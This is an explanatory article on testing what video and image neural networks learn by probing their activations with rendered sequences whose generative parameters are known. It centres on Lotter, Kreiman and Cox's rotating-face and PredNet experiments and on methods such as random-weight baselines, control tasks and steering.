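# Synthetic image sequences with known generative parameters as a test of what neural networks learn

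## How a rendered sequence with known parameters is used to test a network

A synthetic image sequence is a short video that a computer program draws from a list of numbers. Researchers who choose the numbers know everything that went into the video, including which object it shows, where the object starts, and how fast it turns or falls. Since 2015 several groups have fed such sequences to neural networks to find out what the networks compute as they turn pixels into a prediction. The method is part of interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks. Researchers have applied it to small networks trained on rotating faces and, by 2026, to commercial-scale video generators.

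A video network consists of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, its activations. One layer may produce tens of thousands of activations for a single clip. Training sets the weights that produce them, so no engineer has assigned them a meaning. Finding out what a layer represents therefore requires comparing its activations with something known about the clip. A clip of a street or a kitchen doesn't come with a list of the causes that produced it. A person can label the cars and estimate their speeds, but those estimates contain errors, and when they don't match the network nobody can tell which is wrong. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated scenes because exact physical labels are hard to get for real video.

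### From chosen numbers to frames

A generative parameter is a number that the experimenter sets and a program uses to calculate the sequence. A renderer is a program that takes a description of a scene (shapes, surfaces, lights, a camera) and calculates the brightness of every pixel. To make a sequence, the experimenter adds a rule of motion. If a head starts at angle θ₀ and turns at a constant speed of ω per frame, the renderer draws it at θ₀ in the first frame, θ₀ + ω in the second, and θ₀ + 2ω in the third.

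In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) used rendered ten-frame sequences of a face turning about two axes. For each sequence they picked a new face, a random starting orientation and a random constant velocity. The program FaceGen built each face from numbers that fix its identity. When objects fall or collide, a physics simulator replaces the simple rule of constant velocity. Kneifl and colleagues set the starting conditions of rolling, colliding and flying balls, and a simulator calculated their paths.

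Static parameters, such as the identity of a face or its initial angle, are visible in a single frame. It takes several frames to determine dynamic parameters, such as velocity and acceleration.

Rendering provides exact parameter values and, arguably more usefully, lets the experimenter vary each parameter independently. In filmed scenes, causes are correlated. An object close to the camera, for example, looks larger and also crosses the picture faster, so size and speed rise together. When an experimenter draws each parameter separately, an object's size gives no information about its speed. The supply of rendered sequences is also unlimited in principle. Lotter and colleagues trained their network on 16,000 sequences, while Kneifl and colleagues used only 200 videos per scenario.

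The experimenter can also render matched pairs of sequences, which show the same face with the same light and starting angle and differ only in the speed of rotation. Any difference between the network's activations for the two sequences is then due to the speed. Film can't isolate a single factor this way, because two takes of a scene always differ in more than one.

However, a rendered scene contains only what someone thought to put in it. The analysis is limited in the same way. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing as linguists use it, notes that researchers must name a property before testing for it, and so tend to find the properties that seemed relevant beforehand.

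### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs each rendered sequence through a trained network with fixed weights and records the activations of one layer, together with the parameters behind the sequence. The researcher then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a parameter from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes under this name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. The comparison fits mainly because a probe measures the network without changing it.

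Let h be the list of activations for one sequence and y the parameter, say rotation speed. A linear probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each unit of the layer and b is a constant. Ordinary regression picks the w and b that make the squared errors on the training sequences as small as possible. Ridge regression, the usual choice in this work, adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

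Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where i runs over the training sequences, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rows of a matrix H hold the activations and a vector y the parameter values, both with their means subtracted, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy.

The probe needs a penalty on its weights because a layer can have far more units than there are training sequences. The second of the five layers in the network of Lotter and colleagues has 32 channels on a grid of 32 by 32, which makes 32,768 units, and the probe had 4,000 training sequences. With more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of w reproduce the training values perfectly, and they would do so even if the values were pure noise. The penalty singles out a solution with small weights. It multiplies the ordinary solution along each direction of the activations by d/(d +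 λ), where d measures how much the activations vary along that direction across the training set. With λ = 10, a direction with d = 100 keeps 91% of its weight and a direction with d = 1 keeps 9%. A ridge probe therefore relies on strong patterns and nearly ignores faint ones, which protects against fitting noise but also lowers the score of a parameter that a layer encodes faintly. Kneifl and colleagues rescale the units to a common spread before fitting, and they choose λ on the training data alone.

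The score is R², the share of the parameter's variance that the probe predicts on sequences it has never met:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the parameter. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Lotter and colleagues kept 500 further sequences for validation and 1,000 for the final score. With only 200 videos per scenario, Kneifl and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation instead. They divided the videos into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept all the frames of a video in the same part. Splitting a video between parts would inflate the score, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a probe trained on frame 7 could easily predict the parameter for frame 8.

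An R² of 0.7 is hard to interpret without two baselines. The untrained baseline is the score of the same probe on the same network with random weights, and anything the trained network scores above it is due to training. The input baseline is the same probe's score on the network's input, which shows how well the probe does without any processing by the network.

When a probe on a layer beats the input baseline, the layer has made information easier to read, but it has not added any. Alain and Bengio point out that, by the data processing inequality, transforming an input can lose information about its cause but cannot create any. In ResNet-50, a classifier trained on photographs, a linear probe on the raw pixels named the wrong class 99% of the time, while a probe on the last block did so 31% of the time. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the file's contents printed as hexadecimal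 digits. The digits hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person who needs to recognize the lion quickly can't use them. For generators, Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, asks for a stricter comparison, with the model's own running estimate of the finished sample.

### A ball at constant speed

In one example, a ball starts at position x₀ and moves v pixels per frame, so in frame t it is at x₀ + vt. The image is 160 pixels wide. The experimenter draws x₀ and v independently and uniformly, x₀ from 30 to 130 and v from −2 to 2.

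The frame at t = 0 shows only the ball at x₀. Since x₀ and v are independent, no probe, however powerful, can predict v from this frame on new sequences, and the best possible R² is 0. With the next frame included, the two positions are x₀ and x₀ + v. Their difference is v, so a linear probe on the positions needs only the weights −1 and +1 to reach an R² of 1.

A single later frame carries some information about velocity, because at t = 10 a ball near the right edge is more likely to have moved right than left. The variance of x₀ is 833 and that of 10v is 133, so a probe that predicts velocity from the position in this frame reaches R² = 133/(833 + 133), or about 0.14. Researchers who want to show that a quantity needs several frames have to check whether it can be predicted from one. Kneifl and colleagues did this for rolling speed and gravity, and a probe on a single frame of pixels scored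 at chance for both.

Lotter and colleagues chose when to read each parameter with the same consideration in mind. The state of their network at each step depends on the frames before it, so the network has processed one frame at the second step and two at the third. They read static parameters at the second step and dynamic ones at the third, the earliest steps at which each could be available.

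The ball example also shows why the linear probe should be run on the input pixels as a baseline. If the ball is white on a black background, the sum of each pixel's brightness times its column number is proportional to the ball's horizontal position. Position is therefore a linear function of the pixels, and so is velocity when the probe has two frames. A network whose layers score R² = 1 on these sequences has added nothing to what a linear probe can read from the pixels. If instead the background is grey, with half the balls lighter than it and half darker by the same amount, the weighted sum moves in opposite directions for light and dark balls. The two halves cancel, and the R² of the linear probe on the pixels falls from 1 to 0. The two frames still determine the velocity exactly, so a high score in a layer would reflect computation by the network.

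A dynamic parameter can score lower than a static one because of arithmetic alone, without any difference in how well the network handles motion. Suppose a layer's activations give the ball's position with a typical error of half a pixel, independently in each frame. The R² for position is then 0.9997. The difference between two neighbouring frames contains the errors of both, and v varies much less than x₀, so the best linear probe for velocity reaches an R² of only 0.73. With frames ten steps apart, it would reach 0.996.

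### Why random weights score above chance

Lotter and colleagues reasonably expected their untrained network to allow decoding above chance. Random filters scramble an image, but enough of them together preserve most of its information, and a probe can learn to recover part of it. Rectifiers, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, also help, because some filters then respond to a dark ball and others to a light one. After one layer of random filters and rectifiers, a linear probe can handle both kinds of ball, even though the network is untrained. A recurrent network carries its state from one frame to the next, so even random weights mix successive frames and preserve some information about velocity.

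In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues worked out part of this mathematically for a layer that slides one filter across the image (convolution) and then squares and sums neighbouring responses (pooling). They proved that, for any filter, a unit in this layer responds most strongly to a simple wave pattern at the filter's dominant frequency, wherever the wave is positioned. The result is exact if the filter wraps round at the image edges and approximate otherwise. A unit with a random filter therefore responds most strongly to patterns of a certain fineness and tolerates small shifts, and both properties are useful for recognising objects.

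Saxe and colleagues sorted small grayscale photographs into ten classes, using linear classifiers on top of several architectures. Raw pixels gave 28.2% correct, the best network with random weights 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. The random-weight network therefore achieved about four fifths of the trained network's improvement over pixels. On another collection of photographs, Caltech101, they cite earlier work in which random filters gave 53% and trained ones 54.2%. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits. Before training, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the biggest drop at the first rectifier.

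The untrained baseline varies with depth and architecture, so a figure from one network cannot be used for another. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes a test with a deeper network and a larger dataset, in which the lower layers kept random weights. Performance dropped quickly over the first two layers and was near chance from the third on. The baseline also varies from one random draw of the weights to the next, so Saxe and colleagues advise averaging over several draws.

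Without a randomised network as a baseline, an analysis can seem to show that a network has learned something when it hasn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An analogous test gave BERT, a language network, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The paper proposes treating the randomised network as a null hypothesis that every finding has to beat. It also proposes finer variants, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy, to narrow down where a result comes from.

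### How strong a probe may be

A flexible probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that assign words to 45 parts of speech. They added a control task in which each word had a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Adding a hidden layer raised the real score only to 97.3% but the control score to 92.8%, so the extra flexibility mostly helped the probe memorise.

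Rendered sequences are less exposed to this problem than text, where the same words recur in training and test. Each sequence's velocity is freshly drawn, so a probe that memorises its training sequences fails on the held-out ones. The corresponding check is to shuffle the parameter values among the videos and fit the probe again. Kneifl and colleagues did this throughout and got a mean R² of −0.056, about what chance should give.

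Shuffling cannot detect when a probe computes a parameter itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. For example, a large nonlinear probe given the pixels of the light and dark balls will learn to calculate their speed from scratch. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if the activations have lost no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Belinkov reports the opposing argument that measuring how much information a layer holds requires the strongest probe available, since a weak one underestimates it. With rendered sequences, though, there is little doubt that the input contains the information, because the frames were generated from the parameters. The remaining question is whether the layers have put a parameter into a form that a simple readout can use, and a linear probe is the right tool for testing that.

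### Size, speed and angle

Suppose that in a carelessly designed set of sequences, larger balls move faster, with a correlation of r = 0.8 between size and speed, and that a layer encodes size perfectly but speed not at all. If both are measured in standard deviations from their means, the best prediction of speed from size is 0.8 times the size, which leaves an error variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The probe for speed therefore scores R² = 0.64. Testing it on held-out sequences doesn't reveal that it relies on size, because those sequences have the same correlation.

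To show that the probe relies on size rather than speed, one can render new sequences in which the two are independent and apply the old probe unchanged. It still predicts 0.8 times the size, which is now unrelated to speed, so the error variance becomes 1 + 0.64 and R² falls to −0.64. Without this check, the original result would look like a decent representation of speed in a paper. The check is much harder with natural video, since somebody would have to find enough large slow objects and small fast ones.

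Independent sampling does not remove every correlation, because some quantities depend on others by definition. In the collision scenes of Kneifl and colleagues, the size of the total momentum correlates with kinetic energy at r = 0.85, so a layer that encoded only energy would yield an R² of about 0.72 for momentum. They acknowledge that such correlations make it hard to tell which quantity the model encodes.

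The choice of coordinates can also make a score misleadingly low. Angles wrap round, so 359° and 1° are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. If a layer encodes a direction θ perfectly as the pair cos θ and sin θ, and the directions cover the full circle evenly, a linear probe for θ in degrees, counted from −180 to 180, scores only 6/π², or 0.61. This is because no weighted sum of a sine and a cosine can reproduce the jump from 180° to −180°. A probe for cos θ and sin θ on the same activations scores 1. If the angle covers only −90° to 90°, the sine is almost a straight line and the probe for degrees reaches 0.99. Kneifl and colleagues avoid the jump by treating direction as a vector, scoring its components separately and averaging the results.

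### Decoding and use

If the parameters are independent, the coordinates are sensible, and the probe scores far above both baselines, the result shows that the activations vary with rotation speed in a regular way. It doesn't show whether the network uses rotation speed, because the later layers may ignore that variation completely.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) examined this gap in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and for some networks they used only material with main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of mixed material, where chance is 50%. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In a comparison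 on the full task, starting the same architecture with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from about 82% to 61%. In a separate artificial task, probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even though it varied at random with respect to what the networks had to learn. A network trained to recognise faces might likewise carry rotation speed through several layers because nothing in its training removed it.

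Testing whether a network uses a property requires intervening in the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the activations and measure the effect on the network's performance. To remove it, they repeatedly fit a linear probe and delete the direction it relies on. In BERT, a probe's accuracy for a property was unrelated to how much removing that property reduced performance.

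Removal also has a weakness, because an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the removed property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attempt to delete from a network the label it had to predict, which barely changed its performance on that task. The network almost certainly needed that label, so the deletion must have missed something, most likely redundant copies elsewhere in the activations. If the output does change after a removal, that is better evidence that the property matters.

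The opposite intervention is steering, in which the researcher pushes the activations along the direction a probe has found and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the direction stands for "rolls to the right", a generated ball that would have rolled left should roll right instead. Such a change is stronger evidence that the network uses the direction than any R². Steering can still mislead, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods also produced explanations for networks with random weights.

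### Three kinds of video network

A next-frame predictor receives a video one frame at a time and predicts the next one. Each prediction is compared with the actual next frame, so the video needs no labels. Lotter and colleagues built their predictor, PredNet, from stacked layers that each predict their own input and pass only the errors upwards. They expected it to contain generative parameters because, they argued, a network needs at least an implicit model of a head's shape and motion to predict how the head will look as it turns.

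A video encoder, such as V-JEPA, turns a clip into activations that other programs use. V-JEPA is trained to predict the activations for hidden parts of a clip, rather than their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports how often it picked the physically possible clip from pairs of a possible and an impossible one. It was right 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on either. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a successor that supplies the representation for a model that predicts the results of a robot arm's movements. An encoder produces no picture that a person could inspect, so probes are among the few ways to find out what its activations contain.

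A video diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to clips. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise and removes a little in each of many steps. Most such models work on a latent, a compressed code that a decoder turns back into frames. In the models that Kneifl and colleagues studied, the code merges four frames into one and shrinks height and width eightfold. This complicates the single-frame test, because one frame of the code already contains some motion. Unlike the other two kinds of network, a diffusion model generates its own clips, which have no known parameters. Kneifl and colleagues therefore encode a rendered video, add noise to it up to a chosen level, and record the activations while the model performs one denoising step. The activations then correspond to a clip whose parameters are known exactly, though the model did not generate it.

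## Rotating computer-generated faces, 2015 and 2016

In 2015 and 2016 William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox at Harvard University trained two networks to predict the next frame in videos of a turning head. They used probes to find which generative parameters the activations contained. They saw faces as a step between toy patterns and natural images. A head has a three-dimensional shape that no single view shows completely, but a program can describe it with a fairly short list of numbers.

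### A face as a list of numbers

FaceGen, a program from Singular Inversions, builds its faces from 3D scans of real ones. It follows the same principle as a 3D morphable face model, in which every face consists of the same surface points in the same order. If point 500 is the tip of the nose in one scan, it is the tip of the nose in all of them. *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019) explains that this correspondence makes it meaningful to add faces together. Without it, averaging two scans might average a nose with a cheek. Such models also keep the shape and colour of a face separate from the lighting and the camera.

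Once the scans are aligned, a principal component analysis looks for the pattern of displacement, across all points at once, that accounts for the largest share of the differences between the scans. It then looks for the pattern that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Each pattern is a component. One component might widen the jaw while flattening the cheeks, and most have no everyday name. In the notation of FaceGen's manual, the position of point i on a new face is

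vᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼᵢ + Σₖ aₖ uₖᵢ

where vᵢ is the point's position on the average face, vⱼᵢ is its displacement under the j-th symmetric component, and uₖᵢ is its displacement under the k-th asymmetric one. The coefficients sⱼ and aₖ are the numbers that an experimenter can set. Doubling a coefficient moves every point twice as far along that pattern.

FaceGen has 50 coefficients for symmetric shape, 30 for asymmetric shape and 50 for colour. Lotter's doctoral thesis, *Prediction as a Rule for Unsupervised Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describes a random face as 130 such values drawn with mean 0 and variance 1. These values can be treated as coordinates in a "face space" with the average face at the origin. If the draws follow a normal distribution, nearly all random faces lie at about the same distance from the average, √130 or 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

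The head in the 2016 sequences rotates in two ways. Pan turns it about its vertical axis, as when a person shakes their head, and roll turns the picture of the head in its own plane. The generative parameters are the 130 component values, the initial pan and roll angles, and the pan and roll velocities. These 134 numbers account for every difference between two sequences, although each sequence contains 40,960 pixel values.

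### A precedent with still pictures

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) had already trained a network on faces rendered from a similar statistical model of scanned heads. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then redraws it from the compressed version. It reduced a 150-by-150-pixel picture to 200 numbers. The researchers wanted one number to represent the face's azimuth (how far it looks to the left or right), one its elevation and one the direction of the light. They left the other 197 for everything else, such as identity and expression.

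They got this result by using the renderer to make training batches of 20 pictures in which only one cause varied, such as azimuth. Before the network redrew the pictures, they left the azimuth unit's values alone and replaced those of the other 199 units with their averages over the batch. Only the azimuth unit could then account for the differences between the pictures, so training pushed the information about azimuth into it.

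When Kulkarni and colleagues plotted the azimuth unit against the true angle for new faces, the unit followed the angle reasonably well on either side but jumped at 0°, where the face looks straight into the camera. They suggest that the network had learned a kind of switch and processed left-facing and right-facing heads separately. The jump was visible because the exact angles were known. A person labelling photographs by eye would have trouble placing it at 0°, and a single score such as R² would have combined it with all the other errors.

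The training procedure assigned each unit a factor to represent, such as azimuth or identity, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network would separate these factors without that help. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015) trained their network on pixels alone and used the generative parameters only afterwards, to examine what it had learned.

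### Predicting the sixth frame

Each clip in the 2015 experiment shows a new random face that turns about its vertical axis. The starting angle is uniformly distributed between −90° and 90°, where 0° is the frontal view, and the speed is uniformly distributed between 0° and 30° per frame. The network receives five frames and predicts the sixth. At the top speed, the head turns 150° between the first frame and the sixth, so the network may have to draw parts of the face that were hidden at the start.

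Lotter and colleagues trained the network on 4,000 clips. A convolutional encoder first turns each frame into a set of features. These go to a recurrent layer of 1,024 units called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from frame to frame. After the fifth frame, a decoder turns the state of this layer into a picture. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell c, which it updates at every step:

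c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) holds the features of the current frame, h(t−1) is the layer's previous output, and W, U and b are learned. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the same inputs. The cell keeps its old value when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and takes on a new one when f is near 0 and i is near 1. A third gate controls how much of the cell appears in the output h, which the probes take as input.

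One version of the network learned by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels, which produces blur wherever the next frame is uncertain. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting either gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives only 0.25. In a second version, Lotter and colleagues added an adversarial loss. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell predicted frames from real ones, and trained the predictor to produce frames that the discriminator would classify as real. The squared-error version largely left out eyes and ears. The adversarial version included them in detail, but the face sometimes belonged to a slightly different person from the one in the preceding frames.

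For comparison, they trained an autoencoder with the same architecture on the same clips. It received all six frames and had to reproduce the last one. The autoencoder could take the final angle from its last input, but the predictor had to output the same frame without seeing it, so it had to work out the angle from position and speed.

### What the probes recovered

Lotter and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the LSTM's output, using clips the networks had not been trained on. The scores for the starting angle, the speed and the first four components of the face were as follows.

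| Generative parameter | Predictor, squared error | Predictor, with adversarial loss | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial angle | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Rotation speed | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.927 |
| First component | 0.877 | 0.873 | 0.834 |
| Second component | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| Third component | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.655 |
| Fourth component | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.635 |

All the scores are high, but the differences between them are considerable when converted into degrees. The speeds have a standard deviation of 8.7° per frame, so a score of 0.986 means a typical error of about 1.0° per frame and a score of 0.927 means one of about 2.3°. For the initial angle, the typical error is 4° for the predictor and 12° for the autoencoder. The predictor's advantage is much smaller for the shape of the face, where its probe leaves 12% of the variance of the first component unexplained, compared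 with 17% for the autoencoder. Training by prediction therefore helped most with motion, as one would expect from the difference between the two tasks.

The two predictors scored almost the same even though their frames looked very different, so the sharpness of a generated frame was a poor guide to how much information the activations contained. Lotter and colleagues point out that the components determine the shape of the face, which the predictor with blurry frames also estimated well.

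The scores for angle and speed are also higher than the task requires. To draw the sixth frame, a network needs the angle of the head in that frame, which is the initial angle plus five times the speed, but it doesn't need the two quantities separately. If the LSTM had kept only that sum, a linear probe would have reached 0.59 for the initial angle and 0.41 for the speed. The actual scores mean that the activations encoded the two separately. This may help the network with other frames, but may also be a by-product of a recurrent layer that mixes successive frames and discards little.

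Results from the untrained network make the second explanation plausible. Before any training, a probe could decode all the parameters fairly well. Lotter and colleagues report a score of about 0.83 while discussing the first component and speed, but they don't say which of the two it is for. If it is the score for speed, training reduced the unexplained variance from about 17% to 1.4%. If it is the score for the first component, training added only about 0.05, and the autoencoder's 0.834 is no better than the score with random weights. The table has no column for the untrained network, so it doesn't show which reading is correct. It also has no probe on the raw pixels, so it doesn't show how much the encoder and LSTM contributed together.

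### The order of learning

Lotter and colleagues repeated the decoding throughout training. The scores for speed and initial angle rose quickly and levelled off early. Those for the components rose more slowly, and some fell at first, while the network was learning angle and speed.

The pixel error probably explains the order of learning. If the predicted head faces the wrong way, most of the picture is wrong, while a jaw that is slightly too narrow affects only a few pixels along its edge. Gradient descent reduces the large errors first. Lotter and colleagues compare the order with theoretical work in which networks learn the coarse structure of a dataset before the fine structure. The scores in the table fit this pattern too. Later components account for less of the variation between faces, so they tend to change the picture less, and they are harder to decode.

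To see how training changed the activations, they projected the activations for new clips onto the directions that the probes used for speed and for the first component. During training, the points spread out along both directions while the activations as a whole did not get larger, so more of their variation followed the generative parameters. This alone raises the score of a ridge probe, which relies on strong patterns. Part of the improvement during training may therefore come from the network amplifying information that the random weights had already preserved.

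### Moving along a decoded direction

Lotter and colleagues tried an early form of steering to test whether the rest of the network uses the identity information they had found with probes. They recorded the LSTM's output for one face, added a step along the probe's direction for a component, and passed the changed activations to the decoder, which drew a new face. For comparison, they changed the same component in FaceGen and rendered the result.

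The decoder produced realistic faces, especially in the adversarial version. The changes were easiest to see in the cheeks and jaw line, and they generally matched those in FaceGen. This match wasn't guaranteed, because the direction that best reads out a parameter can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the parameter changes. Suppose one unit carries the parameter plus a disturbance, and another carries only the disturbance. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first. Changing the parameter in the input moves only the first unit, but a step along the probe's direction also moves the second, as if the disturbance had changed too, which could have distorted the faces.

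FaceGen can produce the picture that the changed face ought to match. With photographs, a researcher could judge only whether the changed face looks real. Lotter and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, however, and did not report a measure of the agreement. They also applied the test only to components of the face. They could have tested a dynamic parameter in the same way, by pushing the activations towards a higher speed and checking whether the head had turned further in the next frame.

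### Recognising a face from a new angle

The 2015 experiment included a second test of identity, using 50 random faces rendered at 12 angles between −90° and 90°. Lotter and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations for some of the angles and tested whether it could identify the faces at the others. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

They compared the predictors with four autoencoders, which differed in ways that might explain any advantage the predictors had. One was the autoencoder from the decoding comparison. Another had the same architecture but saw clips in which nothing moved. The other two replaced the LSTM with an ordinary layer, one with as many weights as the LSTM and one with as many units. All of them did better than networks with random weights. The squared-error predictor beat every autoencoder, regardless of how many angles the classifier was trained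 on. The adversarial predictor also beat the autoencoders but did moderately worse than the squared-error predictor, perhaps because its pictures were less faithful to the identity of the face.

The result suggests that prediction tends to produce activations in which the same person remains recognisable from different sides. One reason may be that FaceGen's faces are more regular than many natural objects. Of the 130 components, 100 are symmetric, so the visible half of a face largely determines the hidden half. A network that has learned this can draw the unseen half well when a head turns from profile to front.

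### PredNet

The 2015 network had a single recurrent layer between its encoder and its decoder. In PredNet, published a year later, every layer is recurrent and makes its own prediction. The design follows predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that higher brain areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the errors.

Each layer l of PredNet has four groups of units. The target A is what the layer has to predict, Â is its prediction, E is the error, and R is the representation from which the prediction is made. At time step t, with layers counted from 0, Lotter and colleagues define them as follows:

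A₀(t) = x(t), and for higher layers Aₗ(t) = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(Eₗ₋₁(t))))

Âₗ(t) = ReLU(Conv(Rₗ(t)))

Eₗ(t) = [ReLU(Aₗ(t) − Âₗ(t)); ReLU(Âₗ(t) − Aₗ(t))]

Rₗ(t) = ConvLSTM(Eₗ(t−1), Rₗ(t−1), Upsample(Rₗ₊₁(t)))

Conv is a convolution with learned filters, and ReLU is a rectifier. MaxPool halves the height and width by keeping the largest value in each small patch, and Upsample doubles them. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses sliding filters in place of full weight matrices.

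The bottom layer's target is the frame x(t). For a pixel with a brightness of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.5, the error units hold 0.2 and 0. If the prediction is 0.9, they hold 0 and 0.2. One set of units is positive where the frame is brighter than predicted, and the other where it is darker. The next layer receives filtered versions of these errors and has to predict them. If the bottom layer predicted a frame perfectly, it would pass only zeros upwards.

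Each time step has two passes. The first runs from the top layer to the bottom and updates the representations R, using the errors from the previous frame. The second runs from the bottom to the top, compares the predictions with the new frame, and calculates the errors. At the start all representations are zero, so the first prediction is uniform grey. The second prediction is a blurry copy of the first frame, since the network has no information about motion yet. From the third step on, the predictions follow the rotation.

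Training minimises a weighted sum of the error units:

L = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ/nₗ) Σ Eₗ(t)

where nₗ is the number of units in the layer and the last sum runs over all of them. The two error units of a pixel add up to the absolute difference between frame and prediction. The weight λₜ is 0 for the first step and 1 afterwards. Lotter and colleagues compare two choices for the layer weights. In the version L₀, only the errors in the pixels count. In L_all, the errors in the higher layers count as well, with a tenth of the weight. Giving all layers equal weight made the predictions considerably worse.

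### Prediction errors on the rotating faces

The bottom layer of the face network works on 64-by-64-pixel grey images, and the top layer has 256 channels on a 4-by-4 grid. Lotter and colleagues trained the network on the 16,000 sequences, then tested its predictions on new faces and averaged the results over every frame after the first.

| Method | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| PredNet, L₀ | 0.0152 | 0.937 |
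| PredNet, L_all | 0.0157 | 0.921 |
| Encoder-decoder control | 0.0180 | 0.907 |
| Copy of the last frame | 0.125 | 0.631 |

SSIM measures the similarity of images and is designed to match human judgement more closely than squared error does. It equals 1 for identical images. The control has the same overall architecture as PredNet but passes the targets A upwards instead of the errors E. PredNet's squared error is 16% lower than the control's and 88% lower than that of copying the last frame. Most of the improvement over copying therefore comes from using a recurrent network trained on turning heads, which PredNet and the control have in common, and passing errors upwards adds a smaller amount.

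### Decoding PredNet layer by layer

Lotter and colleagues ran linear probes on the representation units R in each layer separately, and ran the same probes on a PredNet with random weights. They published the scores as a graph for the pan and roll velocities, the initial pan angle and the first component. The probes generally decoded the parameters better from the trained networks than from the random one, with the largest difference in pan velocity.

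A possible reason is that pan is harder to compute from pixels than roll. Roll rotates the image in its own plane, while pan hides one cheek, reveals the other, and moves each visible point by an amount that depends on its depth. Estimating pan velocity accurately therefore requires information about the shape of a head, which random filters lack. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by rendering the same rotations of a flat photograph of a face, which would show whether the advantage for pan depends on depth.

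The two versions of PredNet differed most on the first component, which probes decoded better from L_all than from L₀. Yet L_all's error in predicting pixels was 3% higher. Judging the networks by their predictions alone would have favored L₀, which represents the shape of the face less well. Lotter and colleagues chose the network's settings, such as the number of layers, for low prediction error, so other settings might have produced better representations.

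A recognition test confirmed the difference. Lotter and colleagues rendered 25 new faces at seven pan angles and eight roll angles, giving 56 orientations per face. They trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 40 orientations of each face, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits for each training set size. Each network saw a single still frame, although PredNet had been trained only on moving faces. The classifier used the activations of all layers except the bottom one.

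Lotter and colleagues compared PredNet with a standard autoencoder and with a version of the Ladder Network, an autoencoder that learns to remove noise from its input. Both had as many layers and channels as PredNet and were trained on individual frames from the same sequences. For the Ladder Network, they tried a range of noise levels and layer weights and reported the version that classified best. This gave it an advantage over PredNet, whose settings they had chosen for prediction. Both versions of PredNet still did better than the two autoencoders at every training set size, and L_all did better than L₀.

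This supports the decoding result with a measure that doesn't rely on individual components. The probes in the two experiments covered at most four of the 130 components, and a network might encode those four well but still confuse faces that differ in the others. The classifier can use any difference between the faces. But it had to separate only 25 random faces, and random points in a 130-dimensional space lie far apart. A harder test would use faces that are close together in face space, such as those of two siblings.

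### Caricatures

Recordings from monkeys had shown that many neurons in a face-responsive area of the brain fire more strongly the further a face is from the average. According to the theory of norm-based coding, the brain represents a face by its deviation from an average one. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018), Lotter, Kreiman and Cox later used face space to ask whether PredNet's error units also respond more strongly to faces further from the average.

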